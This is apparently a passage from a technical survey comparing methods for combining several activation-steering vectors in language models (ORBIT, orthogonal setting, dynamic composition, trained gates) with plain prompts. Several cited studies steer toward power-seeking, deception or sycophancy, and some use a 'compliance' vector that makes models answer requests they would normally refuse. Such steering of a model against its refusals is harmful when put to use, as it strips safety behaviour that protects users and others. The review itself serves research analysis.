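A set of vectors can fail even if every pair in it works. In the earlier example of a unit that responds only to inputs above 1, three vectors that each add 0.4 cause a side effect that no two of them cause. The total amount of steering also grows with each vector, so the text may be readable with any two vectors but not with the full set.

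Testing pairs of vectors can therefore identify poor combinations more reliably than good ones. If two traits already suppress each other at the intended strength, adding a third is unlikely to help, unless its vector happens to offset part of the damage. Subbiah and colleagues come closest to following traits from one vector to four, but they report averages and don't test whether the results for pairs predict the result for the full set. For now, an operator who wants four traits has to test all four vectors together on the kind of text the model will write.

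## Which methods reduce the interference, and at what cost?

A plain sum adds separately computed vectors, each at a fixed strength that doesn't depend on the others. The proposed remedies change the coordinates in which the vectors are applied, their strength or their order, or avoid fixed vectors. Researchers mostly compare these remedies with a plain sum, so the results rarely show whether a remedy works better than a prompt.

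### Setting a trait to a value

An ordinary steering vector pushes every activation by the same amount, even if the token already shows the trait. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* instead moves each activation to a chosen position along the vector, by the rule that Stolfo and colleagues used for format instructions:

h' = h + (t − h·u)u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, h·u is the activation's position along it, and t is the target position. An activation already past the target moves back. The scale puts the average position of examples with the trait at +1 and the average position of examples without it at −1, so the operator can choose any value in between.

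The researchers first adjust these end points. For each vector, they look for a range of strengths, including zero, over which the trait score rises steeply from near its lowest value to near its highest. For power-seeking, the score flattened out below −0.6 and fell above 0.5, so they made −0.6 the new −1 and 0.5 the new +1.

Overlapping vectors cause the overwriting problem described earlier. Suppose u₁ is (1, 0) and u₂ is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the activation starts at (0, 0). The operator wants the first trait, measured along u₁, at 1 and the second, measured along u₂, at −1. Setting the first trait moves the activation to (1, 0). Setting the second then moves it to (−0.44, −1.08), which leaves the first trait at −0.44. In the opposite order, the first trait ends at 1 and the second at 0.44. In both orders, the trait set last reaches its target and the other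 ends up with the wrong sign.

To avoid this, the researchers write the activation as

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where r is the part at right angles to both vectors, which stays unchanged. The operator sets z₁ to 1 and z₂ to −1, which gives (0.2, −0.6) in either order. This adds little computation. With three vectors and activations of 4,096 entries, projecting an activation takes about 12,000 multiplications, compared with nearly 17 million for a full-size matrix.

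Separate coordinates keep the vectors from overwriting each other, but the vectors can still cancel. At (0.2, −0.6), the coordinates match their targets of 1 and −1, but the positions along the two vectors are only 0.2 and −0.2. The activation would have to move to (1, −3), five times as far, to bring both positions to their targets.

The new coordinates also make no difference if the operator adds to them instead of setting their values, because adding a to z₁ and b to z₂ changes the activation by au₁ + bu₂, which is the plain sum of the scaled vectors.

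### How much control setting gives

The researchers tested pairs of traits with similar vectors, such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They held one trait at −1 or +1, moved the other from −1 to +1, and measured the range of the second trait's score. A wider range means more control. For two-choice questions, the score is the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait over the answer that doesn't. For free text, it is a judge's rating from 0 to 10.

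| Test | Other trait held at | Plain sum | Setting | Setting in separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two-choice | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, two-choice | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, two-choice | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B, two-choice | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B, free text | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, free text | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

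When Llama answered two-choice questions, setting in separate coordinates gave about twice as much control as a plain sum, mostly because of the setting rather than the coordinates. In free text, the same method gave only 15% to 18% more control than the plain sum, and setting without separate coordinates barely worked. This difference between the two tests is hard to explain, and it is a good reason not to judge these methods by answer probabilities alone.

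The results for Qwen fall short of the paper's claim that the method mostly generalises. With the other trait at +1, setting the traits in separate coordinates gave less control than simply adding the steering vectors. In the worst case, the range for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems fell from 1.08 to 0.02 when power-seeking was at +1. The free-text judge scored only the presence of the trait, so these tests don't measure the method's effect on fluency.

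A test with three traits points the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers steered against social bias and toxicity and towards truthfulness, and measured how often the model preferred the wanted answer:

| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Vectors added at their original strength | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Vectors added within the adjusted range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
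| Setting | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting in separate coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Adding vectors made all three scores worse, though adjusting the range avoided much of the damage. Setting values instead of adding vectors improved all three scores. Using separate coordinates then lowered the scores slightly, so an operator gains little from them when the traits don't conflict.

### Warmth without sycophancy

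The paper's main example is a therapy chatbot that should be warm but shouldn't simply agree with everything the patient says. These are the scores out of 100 for the two traits:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain sum | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, added in separate coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
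| Both, set in separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Lowering sycophancy cut warmth by more than half. Adding the warmth vector in a plain sum recovered only 3.5 points. The orthogonalised methods recovered about 16 points, but still left the model much less warm than without steering.

If we read the scores as percentages, the effects of the two vectors were almost exactly additive in the plain sum. The warmth vector raised the log-odds of warmth by about 0.2, both alone and on top of the sycophancy vector. The loss of warmth came from the sycophancy vector, which reduces warmth even when used alone, rather than from the vectors weakening each other.

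It is also unclear how much the new coordinates helped. By the paper's formulas, adding to each coordinate separately is the same as a plain sum, yet the separate additions scored 12 points higher on warmth. The difference must come from the strengths used or from a detail of the implementation. Either could also explain most of the gain from setting the coordinates.

The researchers found that the average activations for high sycophancy and low warmth remained close together after orthogonalisation, and they suggest this explains the remaining loss. But if high sycophancy resembles low warmth, lowering sycophancy should make the model warmer, and it made the model less warm.

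The examples used to build the vectors are a more likely cause. The researchers note that some examples show both traits and hardly any are warm without being sycophantic. Warm answers also tended to differ in length from cold ones, although the researchers had tried to prevent this. Balanced examples of all four combinations of the two traits, as suggested earlier for "concise" and "expert", might help more than new coordinates.

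### Why removing overlap can weaken a vector

Subbiah and colleagues used a simpler form of orthogonalisation, which subtracts from one vector the part that lies along another, and got weak results. This method risks removing the part that made the vector work.

Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.87, 0.49). Their cosine similarity is 0.87, the same as for the power-seeking and coordination vectors in Llama 2. Removing the overlap from v₂ leaves (0, 0.49), about half its length. In the theory of Bigelow and colleagues, the effect of v₂ on its own trait is w·v₂, where the weights w describe how the activation affects that trait. The result depends on w:

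| Weights w | Effect of v₂ | After removing the overlap | After rescaling the rest to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Removing the overlap between two steering vectors destroys most of a trait's effect when that effect comes mostly from the part they share, but does no harm when the shared part has nothing to do with the trait. The cosine similarity is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to tell which one applies. For example, removing the overlap should help if the vectors overlap because both sets of examples contain long answers, but it may remove the kindness if they overlap because both traits involve kindness.

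Personality vectors seem to overlap a great deal. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a vector for each of the Big Five traits and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation among the vectors. Three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation in four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters.

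This is less striking than it sounds, because the analysis normally subtracts the vectors' average first, which leaves at most four components for five vectors. Three components would account for 75% of the variation even if the five vectors were equally long and at right angles. But the measured figures imply that at least one of the five vectors is nearly a weighted sum of the others. If an operator removed the overlaps one vector at a time, little of the last vector would remain. The separate-coordinates method would also become unreliable, because it requires that no vector is a weighted sum of the others.

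Bhandari and colleagues keep the overlap between trait vectors, projecting each vector onto the main components and discarding the rest as noise. With these vectors, Llama 3 8B's trait scores differed by an average of 2.6 points, on a scale from 1 to 5, between steering towards a trait and steering away from it. Fluency stayed at 3.4 or above on the same scale.

Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, fell by up to 6. These tests steered one trait at a time, so they show that the vectors still work after the projection, but not that several combine well. Since the projection preserves the overlap, each vector should still affect the other traits.

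### Rotating activations

*ORBIT* rotates part of the activation without changing its length, to avoid the losses from normalisation. It does this in every layer, just after each normalisation, so it changes the next block's input but not the residual stream itself.

For each trait, the method starts with the difference-in-means vector and adds a second direction, which captures the largest remaining variation between examples with the trait and without it. Together, these directions span a small subspace of the activation space. At each token of the answer, ORBIT then does the following:

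1. It measures the activation's position along each trait vector.
2. It computes a gate for each trait, which is zero if the position is positive and otherwise equals its distance below zero.
3. It multiplies each trait vector by its gate and adds them, which gives a target direction.
4. It turns the part of the activation inside the subspace towards this target, keeping its length, and leaves the rest unchanged.

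Suppose an activation is (−3, −1, 5) and its first two entries represent two traits. The gates are 3 and 1, so the target direction is (3, 1) and the new activation is (3, 1, 5), which has the same length as the original.

A token that leans towards only one of the traits is harder to handle. The paper's pseudocode turns (−3, 4, 5) into (5, 0, 5), which improves the first trait but removes the token's lean towards the second. The paper's overview suggests that the rotation may be limited to the first trait's plane in such cases, which would avoid this loss.

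Rotation also has little effect if the activation has little content in the subspace. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, which adds a push towards each trait after the rotation, again multiplied by the gate. These are the average results for pairs of personality traits on Qwen2.5 7B, with trait scores out of 10 and coherence out of 100:

| Setting | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.13 | 92.9 |
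| Rotation only | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| Rotation and boost | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| Rotation and double boost | 4.12 | 56.6 |

At its normal strength, the boost, which is a form of addition, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain. Doubling the boost damaged the text, as too much addition usually does. It is therefore doubtful that rotation is the main reason for ORBIT's results.

The paper compares ORBIT with a plain sum and with K-Steering, which relies on a trained classifier. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers steered towards up to five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and up to three of five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). Each cell gives the trait score, then coherence to the nearest whole number:

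| Traits steered | Unsteered | ORBIT | Plain sum | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.86 / 90 | 6.14 / 88 | 5.80 / 87 | 4.16 / 84 |
| 2 tones | 4.98 / 90 | 6.09 / 89 | 5.67 / 86 | 4.90 / 86 |
| 3 tones | 5.16 / 90 | 5.65 / 88 | 5.74 / 87 | 4.88 / 88 |
| 4 tones | not reported | 5.16 / 86 | 4.64 / 87 | 4.08 / 82 |
| 5 tones | not reported | 4.90 / 82 | 4.58 / 87 | 4.15 / 80 |
| 1 personality trait | 1.40 / 93 | 2.91 / 90 | 2.20 / 89 | 1.82 / 89 |
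| 2 personality traits | 1.69 / 93 | 3.36 / 90 | 2.27 / 88 | 1.82 / 89 |
| 3 personality traits | 1.86 / 93 | 3.83 / 88 | 2.21 / 89 | 1.85 / 89 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The unsteered average rises from 3.86 to 5.16 across the rows, though it should stay about the same because every tone appears equally often among the single tones, pairs and sets of three. The judge probably rates a tone differently when it scores several at once.

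ORBIT had a clear lead on personality traits, but with three tones it did slightly worse than a plain sum. It also often failed to improve every trait in the set. Across the three models tested, when the researchers steered three tones at once, 39% to 48% of the tones improved with ORBIT and 35% to 40% with the plain sum. For three personality traits, the figures were 58% to 72% with ORBIT and 28% to 58% with the plain sum.

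The comparison also favored ORBIT because it steered every layer, while the plain sum steered only one. Heyman and Vandeputte found that constant vectors worked far better when applied at every layer. A sum of weaker vectors spread over all layers might therefore perform closer to ORBIT.

*ORBIT* also tested whether a separate rotation for each trait works as well as one joint rotation. With empathy and sycophancy as the targets on Llama 3.2 3B, combining separate rotations raised the sycophancy score from 1.94 to at most 2.00, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44. This result supports the joint rotation only if ORBIT ran without its boost.

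The method can also handle traits that conflict. Asking the same model for a more casual and less expert tone raised the casual score from 1.5 to 8.2 and lowered the expert score from 7.3 to 1.4, but it also reduced coherence by about 10 points.

### Changing the strength at each token

Gates limit over-steering by reducing the strength once a token shows the trait. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) describes an earlier approach to the same problem. It recomputes α for each trait at every token, based on how much that trait's vector would change the model's next word.

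The model predicts the next token once without steering and once with the trait's vector at α = 2. The method keeps only the most likely tokens from the two predictions and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then sets α to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, with a maximum of 2:

α = min(Σ p ln(p/q), 2)

Here p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. Suppose a vector for Italian is applied at the start of an answer. Without steering, the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Due", the Italian word for "two", a probability of 0.1. Steering reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, so the method steers strongly.

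A few Italian words later, the model already gives the next Italian word a probability of 0.90, and steering would raise it to 0.95. The divergence is now about 0.02, and the vector has almost no effect.

Scalena and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, which had to answer in Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese while being informal or giving unsafe advice. In most cases, their method gave the best balance between control and fluency (measured by perplexity), though the paper shows these results only in charts. α usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

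Steering only the first token wasn't enough to change the answer's language, although it was enough for the refusals that Zhu and Zhu later tested. In one example, the model began its answer with "Due" but continued in English with "to the arid climate".

The method has two weaknesses. The divergence measures how much steering changes the prediction, but not whether the change is an improvement. If the vector at α = 2 produces nonsense, the divergence is large, so the method may steer hardest where steering does the most damage. The method also computes each trait's α from that trait's vector alone, so it doesn't correct for overlap between vectors.

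The method requires extra computation. With two traits, the model has to make four predictions for each token instead of one: an unsteered prediction, one with each vector, and a final one with both.

For each trait, MAT-Steer, a method from 2025, learns a vector and a gate that sets how strongly the vector acts on each token. Training favours vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other and gates that are mostly closed. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* reports that MAT-Steer's developers found gains over no steering of 8.5 points on bias, 9.5 on toxicity and 12.0 on truthfulness. These gains aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the paper could not fully reproduce the developers' test and its own unsteered model scored much higher than theirs.

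MAT-Steer did poorly in *ORBIT*'s tests. With three personality traits on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average score only from 1.71 to 1.78, while ORBIT reached 3.46. But ORBIT lowered coherence from 97.5 to 91.1, and MAT-Steer left it unchanged.

A second test, on Llama 3 8B, aimed for helpful, coherent and short answers. The judge scored helpfulness, coherence and wordiness from 0 to 4:

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Wordiness |
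|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT without boost | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MAT-Steer made all three scores worse. ORBIT without its boost did no harm, but it changed little except to make the answers somewhat shorter. A competitor ran these tests of MAT-Steer, and the second used a layer that MAT-Steer's developers had chosen for a different version of Llama. The tests show that learned gates don't always transfer well to new tasks, but they don't establish how well MAT-Steer performs at its best.

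### Fitting the vectors in sequence

Sequential Adaptive Steering, from the previous section's paper on personality sliders, fits each vector to activations that the earlier vectors have already steered. The fit of the second vector therefore reflects the first one's side effects, including those that arise in the layers between them, which a change of coordinates at one layer can't account for.

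However, each vector depends on those before it. If the operator turns off the first vector or doubles its strength, the activations change and the second vector may no longer fit them. The result can also depend on the order of the vectors, and five traits have 120 possible orders. The method therefore suits a fixed combination of traits better than one that users adjust freely.

### Following a classifier's gradient

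K-Steering, also from 2025, replaces fixed vectors with a small neural network trained to detect all the traits from an activation. During generation, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most improve the network's scores for the wanted traits, and moves the activation that way.

The direction K-Steering uses depends on the current activation, so the method can in principle handle traits that don't correspond to a single straight line. It can also push less toward traits the network already detects. If it uses the same loss for steering as for training, a trait's share of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that trait. For example, a trait at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and a trait at 0.2 gets 0.8.

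K-Steering had little effect in *ORBIT*'s tests. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average score for two tones was 5.05 with K-Steering and 5.07 without steering. The researchers meant to choose the greatest strength that kept the text coherent, but they only tried strengths up to 32. Coherence didn't fall, so their search may have stopped too early. K-Steering might do better with larger steps, or with more than the one step per token they used.

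A good score from the classifier also doesn't guarantee that the text shows the trait. The classifier learns to recognise traits in ordinary activations, and steering can move an activation to a region where the classifier's predictions are unreliable.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods that these studies tested with several traits. The entries for MAT-Steer and K-Steering refer to the tests in *ORBIT*.

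| Method | Training or tuning | Most traits at once | Coherence or fluency reported | Prompt as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in separate coordinates | Finds a range for each vector | 3 | No | No |
| ORBIT | No training; one boost strength for each combination | 5 | Yes | No |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | No training; α set automatically | 2 | Yes | Yes, worked examples |
| MAT-Steer | Trains vectors and gates for each set of traits | 3 | Yes | No |
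| K-Steering | Trains a classifier for each set of traits and tunes the strength | 5 | Yes | No |

Only Scalena and colleagues compared their method with a prompt for several traits. The prompt contained four worked examples. The model mostly answered in the language of the examples, but its answers didn't reflect whether the examples were informal or unsafe. An explicit instruction might have worked better.

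Running time is a poor reason to choose between ORBIT and K-Steering. *ORBIT* says K-Steering has substantially higher overhead because it computes gradients, but the paper's own formulas suggest otherwise for the settings it tested. With three traits on Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT needs about 2.4 million multiplications per token because it acts at 64 places in the model. K-Steering needs about 0.5 million for one pass through its classifier, and perhaps two or three times as many with the gradient included. Both are tiny compared with the roughly 8 billion multiplications the model needs.

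The preparation each method requires matters more. An operator with a fixed set of traits can train a classifier or gates once and keep using them. If users choose their own combinations, MAT-Steer and K-Steering need retraining for every new trait, while ORBIT needs only a new vector and a new boost strength. Setting in separate coordinates needs only the new vector and its range, but that range comes from testing the vector alone, so the operator must still check that the full combination produces readable text.

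## For several traits at once, are several vectors better than one prompt?

An operator who wants a model to show several traits can list them all in one prompt, add a steering vector for each, or put some in the prompt and use vectors for the rest. One prompt usually works better than several vectors of fixed strength. The main exception is when the model's training makes it resist one of the traits. No published experiment seems to test the mixed approach directly.

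### How well one prompt handles several requests

Prompts also become less reliable as requests add up. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, with requests a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words or writing in lowercase. They counted an answer as correct only if it met every request.

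They also trained a special input token for each request, which makes the model answer as if it had read the request, and another that stands for "and". Unlike steering vectors, these tokens take up positions in the input. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B. "New" combinations contain at least one request that they left out when training the "and" token.

| Method | Two requests | Three requests | Two requests, new | Three requests, new |
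|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 90.7 | 83.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Trained tokens | 90.9 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained tokens and prompt | 92.2 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The prompt's drop from 90.7% to 83.7% is close to what independent failures would produce. If pairs succeed 90.7% of the time, each request succeeds about 95% of the time, so three should succeed about 86% of the time. The new combinations did somewhat worse than the same calculation gives (54%, against about 61%), but some of them are awkward, such as title case in German, which already capitalises all nouns. With three requests, the best and worst orders also differed by at least 15 percentage points on average.

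A prompt can fail more seriously than this when its parts compete, as when models given the two skill files followed only one. Prompting also doesn't reliably separate linked traits, since the cultural values that moved together under steering also moved together under prompting.

The near-zero scores for steering vectors are weak evidence about how well-tuned ones would perform. The few answers that met the requests averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the steering had probably ruined the text. A single direction is also a poor way to specify a range such as 70 to 90 words.

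### Language, conciseness and compliance

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026) tested steering vectors under more favorable conditions. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B towards three attributes: a language other than English, conciseness, and compliance with requests the models would normally refuse. Each vector was a difference in means scaled to length 1.

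They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths (α). Language vectors worked best about a fifth of the way through the model and had almost no success at the latest layer tested, at any strength. The conciseness vector worked best a little before the middle. The best α for language was 4 in both Llama models but 40 and 80 in the Qwen models, whose activations are much larger.

The researchers then reused these settings in combinations. They added each vector at its own layer and summed vectors that shared a layer. For the prompt, they tried three wordings for each attribute and joined the best ones, such as "Answer in German" and "The answer should be brief."

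The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for each attribute and for relevance, which penalises a method that neglects one aim. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. The paper shows the results for combinations only in charts:

| Combination | Vectors compared with one prompt | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and compliance | Higher on average in all four models | Widest in Llama 3.1 8B |
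| Language and conciseness | Generally lower | Greater than for language and compliance |
| All three | Higher in all four models | Greater than for either pair |

Steering therefore did better overall on three aims than on language and conciseness alone. The compliance attribute probably explains this result, which would otherwise seem odd if each added vector makes control harder. Kang and colleagues note that the prompted models often refused. If a prompt scored 0.95 for language, 0.90 for relevance, 0.70 for conciseness and 0.10 for compliance, its harmonic mean would be only 0.29, far below that of vectors that scored 0.60 on all four. The three-way result is good evidence that vectors can change a behaviour that a prompt can't, but weak evidence that they handle three aims better in general.

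The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings and tested the combinations on the same questions. This helps both methods, but probably helps the vectors more, because each vector had 20 settings to choose from and each part of the prompt had only three wordings. Answers in the language and compliance test had at most 64 tokens, too few to show whether the text deteriorates later. In the three-way test, the conciseness score compared every model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B steered for language and compliance, so a model that naturally writes less than Llama would get some credit for conciseness without being steered towards it.

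### Do right angles explain the results?

In all three pairs of attributes, the vectors barely overlapped, with cosine similarities close to zero. Language and conciseness were a partial exception, with a slight positive similarity in later layers. This similarity was larger for languages whose text takes more tokens, so it may partly reflect length. Kang and colleagues suggest that the overlap made this pair less reliable. They also found that in Qwen2.5 32B, adding the compliance vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the compliance vector in late layers.

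This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The overlap appeared mainly in later layers, whereas the operator adds both vectors earlier. Vectors with positive similarity should also strengthen the direction they share rather than cancel it. The conciseness score may matter more, because it counts tokens, and an answer in Korean or Arabic can need more tokens than an equally brief one in English and so score lower.

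*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, gives a stronger reason to doubt that right angles between vectors are enough. It combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal, informal, humorous and truthful, in nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors again had low cosine similarities, but applying each one at a constant strength at every layer gave an average score of 49.6 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for one prompt.

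The researchers then kept the vectors but trained a gate at each layer to set each vector's strength from the current activation, much as Heyman and Vandeputte did for single traits. Unlike theirs, these gates can also make a strength negative. Gates trained separately for each vector scored 64.8 when combined. Training them together, so that each could adjust to the other vector's effects, raised the score to 82.5. The jointly trained gates more often had opposite signs, adding one vector while subtracting the other. The vectors were the same in both cases, so most of the 18-point gain must come from coordinating their strengths.

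### Where the trained gates beat a prompt

A score of 82.5 against 72.4 suggests that vectors with learned strengths beat a prompt, but again much of the lead may come from behaviours that models resist. These are the scores for Aya Expanse 8B when asked for a language, a style and a safety-related attribute at once, averaged over nine languages:

| Style and attribute | One prompt | Constant vectors | Jointly trained gates |
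|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous, compliant | 58.9 | 9.6 | 83.0 |
| Humorous, truthful | 62.6 | 28.9 | 62.3 |
| Humorous, avoiding stereotypes | 82.2 | 34.0 | 78.7 |
| Humorous, non-toxic | 91.3 | 29.0 | 92.6 |
| Formal, compliant | 59.4 | 21.6 | 87.7 |
| Formal, truthful | 70.3 | 54.0 | 81.3 |
| Formal, avoiding stereotypes | 92.7 | 56.6 | 95.3 |
| Formal, non-toxic | 100.0 | 79.4 | 99.6 |

"Compliant" has the same meaning as in the September study. Without those two rows, the prompt and the gates are nearly equal, averaging 83.2 and 85.0. Results for single traits across all nine models show the same pattern. The gates averaged 84.1 and the prompt 80.3, but without compliance and toxic language, the prompt leads 86.8 to 84.8.

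The prompt also had only one simple wording for each trait, such as "Respond in German, humorously", while the gates were trained on example answers from a larger model. The gates didn't transfer fully to questions in seven languages absent from the training, where the prompt scored 0.79 and the gates 0.68, averaged over style traits alone.

Using several constant vectors also seriously damaged general knowledge. On four multiple-choice tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 41.6% with two constant vectors and 63.9% with two jointly trained gates. With two constant vectors, the larger model's accuracy on easy science questions fell from 92.6% to 27.3%, not much better than guessing. Gurgurov and colleagues don't report how much the prompt lowers these scores.

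### Two instructions in the prompt, the vectors or both

Stolfo and colleagues combined instruction vectors for more ordinary requests in Phi-3 Mini. One experiment paired format instructions with length instructions, and another paired lowercase text with avoiding a given word. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best on its own.

They ran both experiments with and without the written instructions. The vectors had to supply both aims when the prompt contained only the question, and otherwise reinforced the instructions. Steering improved both scores in each case, though they mark only the result for lowercase and word avoidance without written instructions as statistically significant.

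These experiments show that two instruction vectors can work together in one small model. They also suggest that vectors can reinforce a prompt with two aims, as the trained tokens did for Radevski and colleagues. In all seven models of their main comparison, the prompt with the tokens beat the prompt alone on new sets of three requests, by 2.4 to 12.7 percentage points. But in both studies, the prompt and the added tokens or vectors had the same aims, so neither study tested using the prompt for some aims and the tokens or vectors for others.

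### What each approach costs

Zhengxuan Wu's *On representation steering* (2025) argues that steering usually saves too little memory and computation over prompting to matter, even though the model doesn't have to read an instruction. A model stores keys and values for every token in the text, so a 100-token instruction in a 4,096-token exchange takes up about 2.5% of that memory, while a steering vector takes up about 0.02%. Wu estimates that either method adds well under 1% to the computation for each new token at that length.

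These estimates leave out the computation for processing the instruction before the answer starts. In a short exchange, a 400-token instruction could be longer than the question and answer together. However, a server can cache the results for a fixed instruction, and a request such as "Answer in German and be brief" is only a few tokens long.

Setting up vectors takes more work than using them. In the September study, testing 20 settings on 70 questions meant generating 1,400 answers for one attribute in one model, and more for language because each target language has its own vector. Testing every combination of settings for three vectors would mean trying 20³, or 8,000, combinations. Kang and colleagues avoided this by reusing the settings found for single vectors. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which introduced K-Steering, describes having to search separately for each vector's settings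 as a drawback of combining vectors.

Moving a trait from the vectors to the prompt may also mean retuning the steering, because the best settings can depend on the prompt. For Phi-3, the best layer for the lowercase vector was 18 without the written instruction and 30 with it. The JSON vector didn't help at any layer without the instruction, but helped at layer 6 with it.

Training gates replaces some of this search, but the training takes time. A joint run for one pair takes about four and a half minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so a single run for each of the 126 pairs takes about nine and a half hours in total. That excludes the time needed to train the separate gates that each run starts from and to find a good learning rate. Each new pair needs another run, and each new model needs its own vectors and gates. To add an aim to a prompt, an operator only has to write another phrase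 and test it.

Steering also requires software that can change activations while the model runs. An operator who can only send text to a model on someone else's server has to use a prompt.

### Dividing the work between a prompt and a vector

When the aims differ in kind, it makes sense to split them between a prompt and a vector. A prompt can state facts, exact numbers and conditions, which a constant vector can't. A vector is better suited to a general tendency, such as brevity or warmth, that the operator wants to adjust by degrees. Using one vector instead of four also avoids much of the loss that Subbiah and colleagues found when they combined style vectors.

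For example, a company might use a prompt to make a support assistant answer in German, quote the refund policy and ask for an order number if the customer hasn't given one. It could then set the assistant's warmth with a vector and adjust α without rewriting the prompt. This is worth the extra work only if asking for warmth in the prompt doesn't give enough control.

The tendency should also suit every answer, since a constant vector is applied to all of them. A strong vector can weaken the prompt's effect, as in the formula of Xu and colleagues, so after adding one, the operator would have to check again that the answers meet the prompt's aims.

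The closest evidence is Stolfo and colleagues' length experiment, in which a vector for brevity helped Phi-3 keep to a sentence limit set in the prompt. An exact instruction in the prompt and a vector of adjustable strength can therefore work together, but here both concerned length. None of these studies gives a model two different traits and compares putting both in the prompt, both in vectors, and one in each.
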